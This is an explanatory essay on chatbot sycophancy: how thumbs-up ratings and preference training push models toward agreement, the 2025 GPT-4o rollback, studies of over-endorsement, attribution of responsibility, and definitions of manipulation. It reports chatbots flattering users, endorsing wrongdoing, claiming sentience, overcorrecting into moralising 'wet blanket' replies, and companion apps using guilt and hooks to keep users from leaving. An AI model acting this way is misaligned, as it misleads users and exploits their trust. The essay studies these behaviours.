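*Folie à deux* normally involves two people who both hold the delusion. Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026), in *Speaking to No One*, argue that a chatbot supplies the confirmation "without belief, intention, or experiential stake". The user does all the believing, and the chatbot only has to keep producing coherent and responsive text. Dohnány and colleagues likewise use "belief" as shorthand for a chatbot's ability to play a character that has beliefs. Augustin and colleagues accept *folie à deux* only as a metaphor, because a chatbot has no delusion of its own to pass on. (Whether anyone is to blame is a separate matter, since people designed the chatbot.)

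Brosnahan and Lipińska think this changes how disagreement works. A friend who tells someone that their suspicion is unfair puts the friendship at risk, which helps the person take the objection seriously. A chatbot risks nothing by objecting, so users may treat the objection as a formality. If it denies understanding them, they may decide that its makers have forbidden it to admit the truth. This is a philosophical argument, not an experimental finding. It could explain why some attached users ignore disclaimers, but the results on conspiracy theories show that a chatbot with nothing at stake can still talk people out of beliefs. Attachment may explain the difference, since those conversations lasted only three rounds.

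Moore and colleagues found that all 19 users in the logs expressed romantic interest in the chatbot or a strong friendship with it. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to present itself as sentient. These replies didn't come from affection, but they gave users the sign of feeling they had asked for.

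If the chatbot's side of the loop consists only of text, starting a new conversation without stored memories should clear it. But the user's beliefs remain, and the user can put the text back. One person in the logs had the chatbot write a message to preserve its personality, then pasted it into conversation after conversation and kept revising it. The chatbot eventually told the user that the message had produced "emergent behavior".

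Users can also add text that works against the belief. In *Recalling Too Well*, sycophancy fell sharply with every memory system when the user admitted a mistake in the stored conversation. The person with the difficult partner could do the same by asking the partner about the lateness and, if there was an innocent explanation, telling the chatbot.

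## How users' approval trains chatbots to agree

A user who gives a chatbot's reply a thumbs-up can affect strangers' conversations, because the designer may train the next version on such ratings. Suppose a user says their partner was late, and the chatbot suggests a suspicious reason. Telling the chatbot that the real reason was innocent corrects only that conversation. But if enough users give a thumbs-up to replies that blame their partners, the next version may also tell people who have never rated anything that their partner is in the wrong.

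### From a rating to other people's answers

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company scores its models' answers during post-training. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI chooses the signals and the weight of each one.

One common signal comes from the reward model trained on people's comparisons, which is also called a preference model. In the standard version, it gives each answer a score such that:

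raters' odds of preferring A to B = e^(score of A − score of B)

Designers usually also penalise the chatbot for drifting far from its earlier behaviour. In an idealised version of the training, the chatbot's odds of giving answer A rather than B become:

new odds = old odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β lets the ratings change the chatbot more. A slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the chatbot. Suppose raters prefer an agreeable answer to a frank one in 59 of 100 comparisons, odds of 1.44 to 1, and the chatbot starts out giving both equally often. If β is 0.2, the new odds are 1.44 to the fifth power, or about 6.2 to 1, and the chatbot now agrees 86% of the time. The value of β is invented, and real answers differ in much more than how agreeable they are.

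### How often chatbots take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did.

| What the models responded to | People endorsed the action | Models endorsed the action |
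|---|---|---|
| 3,027 general requests for advice | 39% | about 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose writer other users had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as faking a signature | no figure | 47% |

The paper describes the gap in the first row as "48% more", but its chart measures it from the human rate of 39%, so the paper appears to mean 48 percentage points. The human rate in the second row is zero because the researchers picked only posts that had received that verdict. In one of these cases, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, someone had hung their trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had no cans.

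These rates count only the answers that clearly took a side. For the general requests, a typical model did that in 885 of 3,027 cases. The 87% therefore means that when chatbots give a verdict, it is usually the one the user would like, not that they endorse nearly everything.

In July 2026, *Science* published a letter about the study, Shaoshuai Meng's *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng accepts the main findings and calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals derived from user preference". His main criticism is that strangers on Reddit may be a poor standard of comparison, since people are sycophantic in ordinary life too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). A friend of the person with the trash might well have been kinder. In their response, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human baseline is right, because people use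 the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose strangers because many users expect a chatbot to be neutral. That standard seems fair when someone asks who was right in a quarrel, but less so when someone wants comfort.

### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels, as the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or critical chatbot. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored, on a seven-point scale, after sycophantic replies than after critical ones.

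| | Imagined quarrels (804 people) | Imagined quarrels (801 people) | Real conflicts (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Willingness to repair covered apologising, taking the initiative to improve things and changing one's own behaviour. In messages to the other person, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after critical replies from the chatbot, compared with 50% after sycophantic ones. One reason may be that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

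The study had no neutral condition, so the table can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. Critical replies may have caused part of the gap by making people less sure of themselves. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, which included people who had no chat, suggests that flattery makes people surer and criticism makes them less sure. Nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of the people who became surer may have been right.

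Despite these effects, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the experiment on real conflicts and one of the others, they also trusted the sycophantic AI 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair". The replies influenced people's judgements more when they thought the adviser was objective, and about equally whether they believed a human or an AI had written the reply. Approval is therefore a poor safeguard, because people can't mark a chatbot down for flattery that they mistake for an impartial opinion.

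### What ratings reward

Sharma and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the ratings of Claude's users. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true for distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions. The share fell below average when the conversation contained signs that the user had acted against their own judgement or values. It stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they still held it. Timing may explain much of the difference, because users can rate a message Claude has drafted before they see how its recipient reacts.

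The finding that users gave low ratings after regret is partly circular, since Sharma and colleagues often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret. The high ratings are more informative, but they apply to whole conversations and come only from people who chose to rate. They also don't show that the same people would have rated a more careful answer lower. Someone who gave a thumbs-up to a harsh verdict might have been just as pleased with a good question.

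Comparisons between two answers avoid that problem. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to check whether people preferred the more validating answer in three large public datasets. Most of the researchers' evidence points to a weak preference:

| Dataset | Who compared the answers | Preferred answer more validating | Preferred answer less validating |
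|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% |

The remaining comparisons were ties, and leaving them out of the top row gives the 59% in the earlier example. Much of the preference was for agreeing with users who were right, which isn't sycophancy. But on moral or personal claims that the grader judged invalid, Chatbot Arena's users preferred the more validating answer by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less validating one. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena's ratings are the most like those of users judging advice about their own quarrels, so the modest averages may understate the problem where it does the most harm.

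### Whether preference models pass this on

Designers can train chatbots on something other than raw approval. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude wrote 3,600 conversations in which the user wanted, for instance, a claim confirmed or a decision made, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each of these prompts. Another Claude model marked the disempowering ones, such as a direct moral verdict where the chatbot could have asked about the user's own values.

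The preference model then selected the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large sets of these answers. If it had favoured disempowering answers, their share of the selected answers would have risen as the sets grew, but the share hardly changed in either direction. The preference model therefore didn't reproduce the preference seen in users' ratings, but it didn't counteract it either, so a chatbot that already tended to give verdicts would probably keep doing so. Near-identical answers were sometimes marked differently, and this noise could have hidden a small effect.

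Other evidence suggests that much of the tendency is present before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three small models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. On three tests of sycophancy, the copies trained on example conversations but not yet on preferences scored at least 92% as high as those trained on both. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. OLMo 3 showed a larger rise later, echoing users' opinions 81.8% of the time after preference training and 93.5% after a further stage that rewarded automatically checkable answers.

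Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may be more to blame than users' preferences. Their work is good evidence that ratings aren't the whole explanation, but users could still have contributed indirectly. OpenAI writes that existing models produce some of its training examples. If earlier ratings had made those models agreeable, the examples could pass the tendency on to new models. Results from the three small models also can't show what happens when a company adds ratings from a service with hundreds of millions of users, as OpenAI did in 2025.

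### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered people and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed the problem and changed the system prompt. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

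According to OpenAI's longer account, the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer training data. Each change had looked useful by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift. This was an early assessment, and the company didn't publish a test that removed only the ratings, but it fits the arithmetic above, in which the effect of a slight preference depends on how much weight the designer gives it.

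Users' approval also helped the update get released. OpenAI first tried it on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

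Many people remained fond of GPT-4o after OpenAI withdrew the update. When the company replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought it back within days. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from roughly the first week. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Many objected to losing the choice of model. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of what ordinary users thought.

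The campaign continued for months, and Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts up to March 2026 for *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users responded by building their own versions.

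The campaigners wanted a model they had used for over a year, and many valued its creativity or had built their work around it, so it would be unfair to call the whole campaign a demand for flattery. But their approval affected other people's chatbots. OpenAI says feedback from users who missed GPT-4o directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality and new settings for warmth. A setting is easier to defend than a more agreeable default because it changes the answers only for users who choose it.

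### Sycophancy in late 2026

Newer models seem to be less sycophantic, though much of the evidence comes from the companies that make them. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has fallen with each generation of Claude, but not to zero. Its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 found markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more "wet blanket" answers, which are too discouraging or moralising. Designers can therefore overcorrect. For example, a chatbot that always defends a user's partner can also mislead the user, because sometimes the partner really is treating them badly.

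Personalisation works against this progress. In October 2026 Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported testing 14 models on messages that invited undeserved agreement. Putting a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Even an earlier conversation with somebody else's persona raised it, so a match with the user's own views can't fully explain the effect.

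No single figure describes how sycophantic current chatbots are. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that published levels vary with the model, the topic and the language of the question. Companies often tune their consumer apps to be warm and supportive, so test results for the underlying model may not match how the app behaves.

### Whether one rating makes a user a contributor

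Suppose the person with the difficult partner gives the chatbot's verdict a thumbs-up, and the designer trains a new version on that rating and ten million others. A stranger then gets an equally hasty verdict and ends a good relationship. The person who gave the rating could argue that they had nothing to do with it, since the stranger would almost certainly have received the same answer anyway. They may have meant the rating only as thanks, and they had no say in whether the company used it or how much weight it got.

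Every rater can say that their own rating made no noticeable difference. If that excuses all of them, then nobody contributed to a change that their ratings together produced. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a similar puzzle in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice, and together they cause agony. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no perceptible difference by itself.

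Another reply doesn't depend on sets of acts. A rater's effect on any one stranger can be negligible without being negligible overall, because a chatbot gives a very large number of answers. In the earlier example, raters preferred the agreeable answer 59% of the time and the trained chatbot gave it 86% of the time. With ten million comparisons, one rater who switches from the frank answer to the agreeable one raises that 86% by about 0.000025 percentage points, or one answer in four million. If the chatbot then answers 100 million such questions, about 25 people get the agreeable answer because of that rater. Real training is less smooth, so one rating might change nothing or might change more, and many of those 25 answers would be harmless or even right.

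These replies give good reason to think that a rater whose rating is used in training contributes causally, at least on average, but much weaker reason to blame the rater. Parfit's torturers know what their buttons do, whereas a typical user doesn't know where a rating goes and may sincerely think a flattering answer was fair. The designer also decides how much ratings affect the answers strangers get, and can leave them out entirely. If Yang and colleagues' results hold for larger chatbots, even all the ratings together may account for only a small part of the sycophancy.

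Raters have less of an excuse if they know that a chatbot is flattering them and that the company trains on ratings, but still mark down every frank answer, because they have some knowledge and some control. Someone who organises thousands of others to do the same has far more influence than a single user. A paid worker who compares answers all day also has more influence, but is following the designer's instructions, so much of the blame falls on the designer.

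Everyone else contributes only a little to this training, so they need to take only a small precaution. For example, the person with the difficult partner could wait to rate the advice until the partner has replied.

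## Whether relying on a chatbot makes people feel and seem less responsible

If the partner replies angrily, the person may decide that the message was really the chatbot's. Some Claude users who regretted sending such messages wrote "it wasn't me". A friend might agree, or might point out that nobody made them send it.

The person's reaction reflects felt responsibility, which is how far people see their actions as their own. The friend's reaction is assigned responsibility, which is how far observers hold someone accountable. Neither reaction shows who is actually responsible. People feel guilty about accidents they couldn't have prevented and untroubled by harm they could easily have avoided, and observers often don't know what the person knew at the time.

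Feeling less responsible and seeming less responsible to others both still have consequences. People who feel less responsible have less reason to check the next draft or apologise for the last one. Consistent with this, people were less willing to make amends after a sycophantic chatbot had sided with them in a quarrel. Observers' views matter partly because some observers serve on juries.

### Credit and blame among students who used ChatGPT

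Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, gave 342 undergraduates at a Chinese university 24 multiple-choice questions on reasoning, reading data and judging whether claims were credible. All the students gave a first answer and rated their confidence. A third then answered again unaided, and another third answered again after discussing the question with ChatGPT. The rest also discussed it with ChatGPT, but before giving a final answer they had to explain their own reason for their answer, identify which part of ChatGPT's explanation rested on evidence rather than fluency, and say what would make them reject its recommendation.

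After learning whether they were right, students rated how much the result was due to their ability, their effort, ChatGPT's advice and the difficulty of the task. Ren combined these ratings into an index of self-serving bias. Students scored high if they credited themselves for right answers and blamed ChatGPT or the task for wrong ones.

| | Unaided | ChatGPT | ChatGPT with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
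| Final answers that were correct | 65.8% | 72.4% | 75.1% |
| Rise in confidence (0–100 scale) | 1.5 | 8.9 | 5.6 |
| Wrong advice accepted | – | 62.4% | 39.7% |
| Self-serving bias (−6 to 6) | – | 0.42 | 0.21 |

The bias was small in both groups, and some of the blame placed on ChatGPT was fair. By the study's figures, about three-quarters of the wrong answers in the ordinary ChatGPT group repeated a mistake ChatGPT had made, compared with about half in the reflection group, so the first group had more reason to blame it. The index also isn't meaningful for students who worked unaided, so the study can't show that using ChatGPT makes people more self-serving than they already were.

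Ren also concludes that students in the ordinary ChatGPT group underestimated how much they relied on it, and that reflection nearly closed the gap. This result is doubtful. Ren reports that their final answers matched ChatGPT's 59% of the time, but the other figures imply a much higher rate. ChatGPT was wrong on 33.7% of the questions, and students followed it on 62.4% of those, or 21% of all questions. Even if they were right every time they rejected wrong advice, they must have followed correct advice on about 60% of all questions to get 72.4% right. Their answers would then have matched ChatGPT's at least 81% of the time.

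The method also can't show that students in general underestimated their reliance. Students rated ChatGPT's influence from 1 to 7, while Ren measured their actual reliance as a share of answers and converted both to scores relative to the average student. Such scores can show that one group underestimated its reliance more than another, but not which ratings would have been accurate.

The effect of reflection on accepting wrong advice is better supported. Ren randomly assigned students to two groups, and ChatGPT was about equally accurate in both. Reflection added about 18 seconds per question, and students in both groups still followed most of the correct advice. The person with the difficult partner could ask the same three questions before sending a draft. But these students were answering test questions in a single session, and they accepted two in five of the wrong recommendations even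 so.

### Leaving the dishonest part to a machine

People might also use a machine to avoid feeling responsible for something they already want to do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a game in which people saw ten die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others gave instructions to a simple program that reported for them. The share who were honest depended on how they gave those instructions:

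| How people reported the rolls | Honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Told the program which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports for it to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make cheating easier because people can profit from a lie without having to spell it out. The pattern was nearly identical in a second experiment, where people could choose whether to delegate. But the figure for the dial may exaggerate the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have looked honest about 14% of the time.

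The explanation also depends on what people felt, which the experiments don't establish. Afterwards, the researchers asked many questions about moral emotions and found no clear pattern in the answers. People may have felt less responsible when they used the dial, or they may have been unsure what a middle setting would do.

Writing to a chatbot in ordinary language did not have the same effect as the dial. In a later experiment, people asked for cheating in about a quarter of their written instructions, much like the rate with explicit rules. They did so about as often whether they were writing to a person or a machine. In a similar game about taxes, they asked machines to declare slightly less income than they asked people to (82.9% against 85.0%). So cheating seems to depend more on how vague an instruction can be than on whether it goes to an AI. Asking a chatbot to make one's side of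 a quarrel "more convincing" is closer to using the dial than asking it to invent an insult the partner never used.

In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people divided money between themselves and someone else, and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave away less. People were more likely to involve the AI if they assigned more responsibility to it, or if they usually cared more about others. This fits the idea that some people use an AI to avoid feeling guilty. However, people chose whether to involve the AI, so involving it may not be the reason they gave less.

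In the die game, people who delegated to a machine decided how honest to be, and the machine carried out their decision. Persuasion almost reverses these roles. When a chatbot persuades someone to send a harsh message, the chatbot supplies the idea and the person carries it out.

### Feeling responsible after taking advice

An earlier experiment, *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), did test advice. It had 1,817 people roll a die in private and report the result, which earned them between £0.50 and £3. Some first read advice to lie or to be honest, written by another person or by GPT-J, an early language model. Advice to lie increased lying, but advice to be honest did not increase honesty. The AI's advice had much the same effect as human advice, even when people knew its source.

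In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) found that people also felt they shared responsibility with an AI adviser as much as with a human one. This comparison between advisers doesn't show how much less responsible people feel than they would with no advice.

In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), military cadets played drone operators deciding whether to attack. They reported feeling less responsible when they interacted with an AI. But an indirect measure of their sense of agency, the feeling of making something happen, rose in the morally difficult cases. How responsible people say they feel may therefore differ from how much they experience an action as their own.

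Advice can also leave people feeling that a chatbot's judgement is their own. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that people followed ChatGPT's moral advice whether or not it gave reasons, and argues that they wrongly believed an argument had convinced them. Such people might feel fully responsible because they think they worked out the answer themselves. Users who say "it wasn't me" have the opposite reaction, perhaps only after the advice turns out badly.

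### How observers divide responsibility in imagined cases

In a vignette experiment reported in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, Liu and Li (2026) had 300 adults each read one of three short invented stories about a legal decision that went wrong because it gave too little weight to mitigating information. The stories varied the roles of an AI system and a human reviewer, and readers rated how responsible the system and the reviewer each were, from 1 to 7.

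| What the story described | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI organised documents, and the human weighed the evidence alone | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| The AI made a recommendation that the human could inspect, change or reject | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| The AI did most of the analysis, and the human mainly checked for procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 |

Readers learned from the stories how much control the human had, and people normally hold someone less responsible for a mistake they had little chance to catch. The ratings therefore partly reflect how much control the stories gave the human, as Liu and Li acknowledge. A story in which a junior colleague did most of the analysis might have produced similar ratings. To show that involving an AI in itself takes responsibility away from people, the experiment would need to include such a comparison and vary the reviewer's control separately from the AI's abilities.

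The middle story is most like taking a chatbot's advice, since the human could reject the recommendation. In that story, readers held the human more responsible than the AI. Between the first and last stories, the human's rating fell by 1.69 points while the AI's rose by 2.77, so readers didn't treat responsibility as a fixed amount to divide between the two.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) comes closer to persuasion because in some of its stories an AI instructs a person, while in others a person instructs an AI. Whoever receives the instruction hacks into bank accounts. Readers rated how much the person and the AI were each to blame, from 0 to 100.

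| Instruction | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person tells AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| Person tells AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI tells person to make money by hacking | 87 | 57 |
| AI tells person to make money, and they choose hacking | 94 | 26 |

When the instruction specified hacking, the person got the same high rating whether they gave the instruction to the AI or followed it from the AI. So readers did little to excuse someone for following an AI's instructions. They were much more lenient towards a person who gave the AI only a general goal, but that person had not asked for anything illegal and was not being vague in the hope that the AI would cheat.

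Observers' ratings also depend on who else is in the story. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests, observers judged the user less harshly, even though this version also said that the user had left the AI unsupervised. Judgements of the AI hardly changed. The stories involve hacking a bank, which is obviously wrong, so they are weak evidence of how observers would judge someone who follows advice that seems reasonable at the time.

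### Punishing real people who followed advice

The 2025 experiment by Leib and colleagues is the closest test of how observers treat advice, because it involved real choices and real money. Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to an environmental charity. Some had first read advice from a person or from GPT-4. A separate group of 633 Americans then judged the possible combinations of advice and choice. For each one, they could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish the decision-maker, who lost three points for every point spent.

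They spent an average of 5.41 points to punish someone who made a selfish choice without advice, 4.34 (about a fifth less) if the person had followed advice to be selfish, and 6.12 if the person had ignored advice to share. It made no detectable difference whether the advice came from an AI or a human.

The evaluators also divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (entirely the decision-maker's) to 100 (entirely the adviser's). When someone had followed selfish advice, the average was 36 for an AI adviser and 38 for a human one. Most of the responsibility stayed with the person who acted, as it did in the story where an AI told someone to hack a bank. This evidence suggests that observers treat advice as a partial excuse, and that they excuse people about equally for following an AI's advice and a human's.

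Relying on advice might be a weaker excuse for someone who asked for it. These decision-makers received advice without asking, whereas a chatbot user may tell one side of a story and keep asking until the chatbot agrees. But the excuse might be stronger if the advice was persuasive, which the evaluators couldn't judge because they knew only which option it favoured.

### Responsibility for the answer and for the act

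Chatbot users seem much less willing to blame users when asked about the chatbot's answers. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, surveyed 220 British and American ChatGPT users about who was responsible for its misleading answers. About 50% chose ChatGPT's designers or creators, 21% chose ChatGPT itself and 10% chose users. The researchers had picked people who said they had received misleading answers, so the sample may have been more critical of ChatGPT than most users.

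The researchers also interviewed 12 of the participants. Nine said that ChatGPT couldn't be held responsible because it lacks consciousness or doesn't mean to deceive. Eight named its developers as responsible, and four put some responsibility on users, mostly for not knowing enough about how to use ChatGPT.

These views don't conflict with the punishment experiment. Survey respondents judged who was responsible for a misleading answer, not for what a user did next, and most of the problems they described were oversimplified or outdated information. The friend of the person with the difficult partner could blame both the company, for a chatbot that judges people on almost no information, and the person, for sending the message.

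## Whether asking for influence makes the user responsible for it

The company could reply that the person asked for all of it. They wanted a verdict on their partner and then a message to send, and the chatbot supplied both. It does seem unfair to request something, use it, and then complain about its influence. In steps, the company's argument is:

1. The user sought the chatbot's influence.
2. Influence that a person seeks is not manipulation.
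3. Someone who acts free of manipulation, with control and knowledge, is morally responsible for the act.
4. The user had control and knowledge.

So the user is morally responsible for sending the message.

If all four premises are true, the user is open to blame. That doesn't clear the company, since both can be to blame for the same message.

Premise 1 has plenty of support. Anthropic lists "what should I do?", "write this for me" and "am I wrong?" among the things people ask Claude. But users don't always get the kind of influence they asked for. Someone who asks "am I wrong?" is usually asking for an honest opinion. If the chatbot tells them what they would like to hear, it influences them in a way they didn't request.

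### What counts as manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally steers a person's decision by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. The person doesn't notice this and couldn't easily notice it by trying. Rational persuasion and coercion aren't manipulation, because the person is openly given reasons or openly threatened.

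Guilt trips and nagging don't fit easily into this definition, which requires manipulation to be hidden, because the target usually notices them. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt trips are usually failed attempts at hidden ones. They would call someone who keeps trying this manipulative, but would say the target has been manipulated only if unaware of the attempt. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, argues that the definition misses clear cases. For example, an estate agent can fill a house with the smell of fresh cookies, and buyers who recognize the trick may still like the house more. Klenk also objects that the definition makes training victims to spot manipulation the obvious remedy, when it would be better to regulate the manipulator.

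The philosopher Robert Noggle has defended the view that manipulation is a kind of trickery, one of several competing views described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). On this view, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, emotions or attention go wrong, for example by getting them to believe something false, feel undeserved guilt or focus on something that hardly matters. Iago does this when he tricks Othello into jealousy. Trickery doesn't cover nagging or sulking, which work by making refusal unpleasant, so other philosophers also count pressure short of coercion as manipulation, such as a doctor making clear how upset they will be if the patient refuses a drug. *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) tries to cover both trickery and pressure with one definition. According to Klenk, Noggle's revised account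 rests on the intention to make someone commit a mistake.

By Klenk's own definition, influence is manipulative if it aims at an effect and its method wasn't chosen to show the person good reasons. Klenk calls this indifference. The definition doesn't require any intention to mislead, so a campaign that picks a frightening image because it wins votes is manipulative even if nobody involved cares whether the image misleads. The definition can also apply to automated systems, because we can ask what a method is for without asking what the system intends.

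On any of these definitions, people can be manipulated by influence they sought, so premise 2 is false as it stands. A customer can ask a dishonest broker for advice and be secretly influenced and tricked. A patient can ask for a doctor's opinion and then give in to the doctor's displeasure. Someone can download a health app for motivation and get whatever messages keep them exercising, whether or not the messages give good reasons.

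The view that users are responsible for influence they ask for is partly right, because people do sometimes want a push. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) note that people seek coaching in areas such as weight management and willingly submit to persuasion there. They also note that a fitness coach may mix sound health evidence with body shaming. A client who asked for that treatment has a weaker complaint than one who asked for an exercise plan. But such consent seems to affect whether the manipulation is wrong, not whether it is manipulation, and Klenk leaves open whether consent can make manipulation permissible. The consent also has to be sound. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so permission that an app got by pressuring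 a user doesn't excuse the pressure.

### A chatbot that agrees because training rewards agreement

Suppose the chatbot called the partner manipulative because its training had favoured agreeable answers. The hidden-influence definition partly fits this case. The influence is hard to see, since people often describe flattering replies as objective, and it exploits their wish to be right. But Susser and colleagues require an intention, and probably nobody at the company meant to turn this user against their partner. The case would be different if the company knew that its ratings rewarded flattery and kept using them because flattered customers come back.

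*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), a paper on the risks of AI systems that communicate in language, uses a definition that does not require intention, so that developers will notice harmful behaviour whatever its origin. The paper acknowledges that this definition may be too broad.

Whether a chatbot's agreement counts as manipulation under the trickery view depends on the version of the view. The user ends up more confident than the evidence allows, which is the kind of faulty belief that manipulators try to produce. But some versions also require the manipulator to regard the belief as faulty, and it is doubtful that a chatbot has any view of the belief. The pressure view doesn't apply, because agreement puts no pressure on the user.

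Klenk's definition of manipulation as indifference fits best. Klenk suggests comparing a system's reply with the one it would have given if it had aimed to show the user good reasons. Here, that reply would probably have included a question about how the partner saw the quarrel, and the difference suggests that something other than that aim shaped the actual reply. In 2024 Klenk treated chatbots tuned for their effect on users as a future possibility, but OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings in 2025 came close to it. However, some of the other signals OpenAI used rewarded accuracy, so a sycophantic chatbot is at most partly indifferent. Klenk also admits that the definition might make every generative AI system manipulative, in which case it couldn't separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones.

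The person with the difficult partner can therefore say that the chatbot manipulated them in Klenk's sense, but this evidence doesn't show that anyone set out to deceive them.

### Companion apps that object to goodbyes

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app and counted those that used an emotional tactic to delay the user, such as guilt or a hint of something still to come. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies did so, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none.

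The paper calls these "real farewells", but OpenAI's GPT-4o played the users, and each conversation lasted only four exchanges before a scripted goodbye. The apps' replies were real, so the audit is good evidence of how the apps respond to new users, but weaker evidence of how they respond to someone who has used them for a year.

The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each participant talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read a similar goodbye and reply and rated, among other things, whether the company deserved to be sued.

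| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages the user sent | Company deserves to be sued (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16.6 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 16.2 |
| Says that it needs the user | 0.93 | 31.0 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 20.5 |
| Says that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 17.2 |
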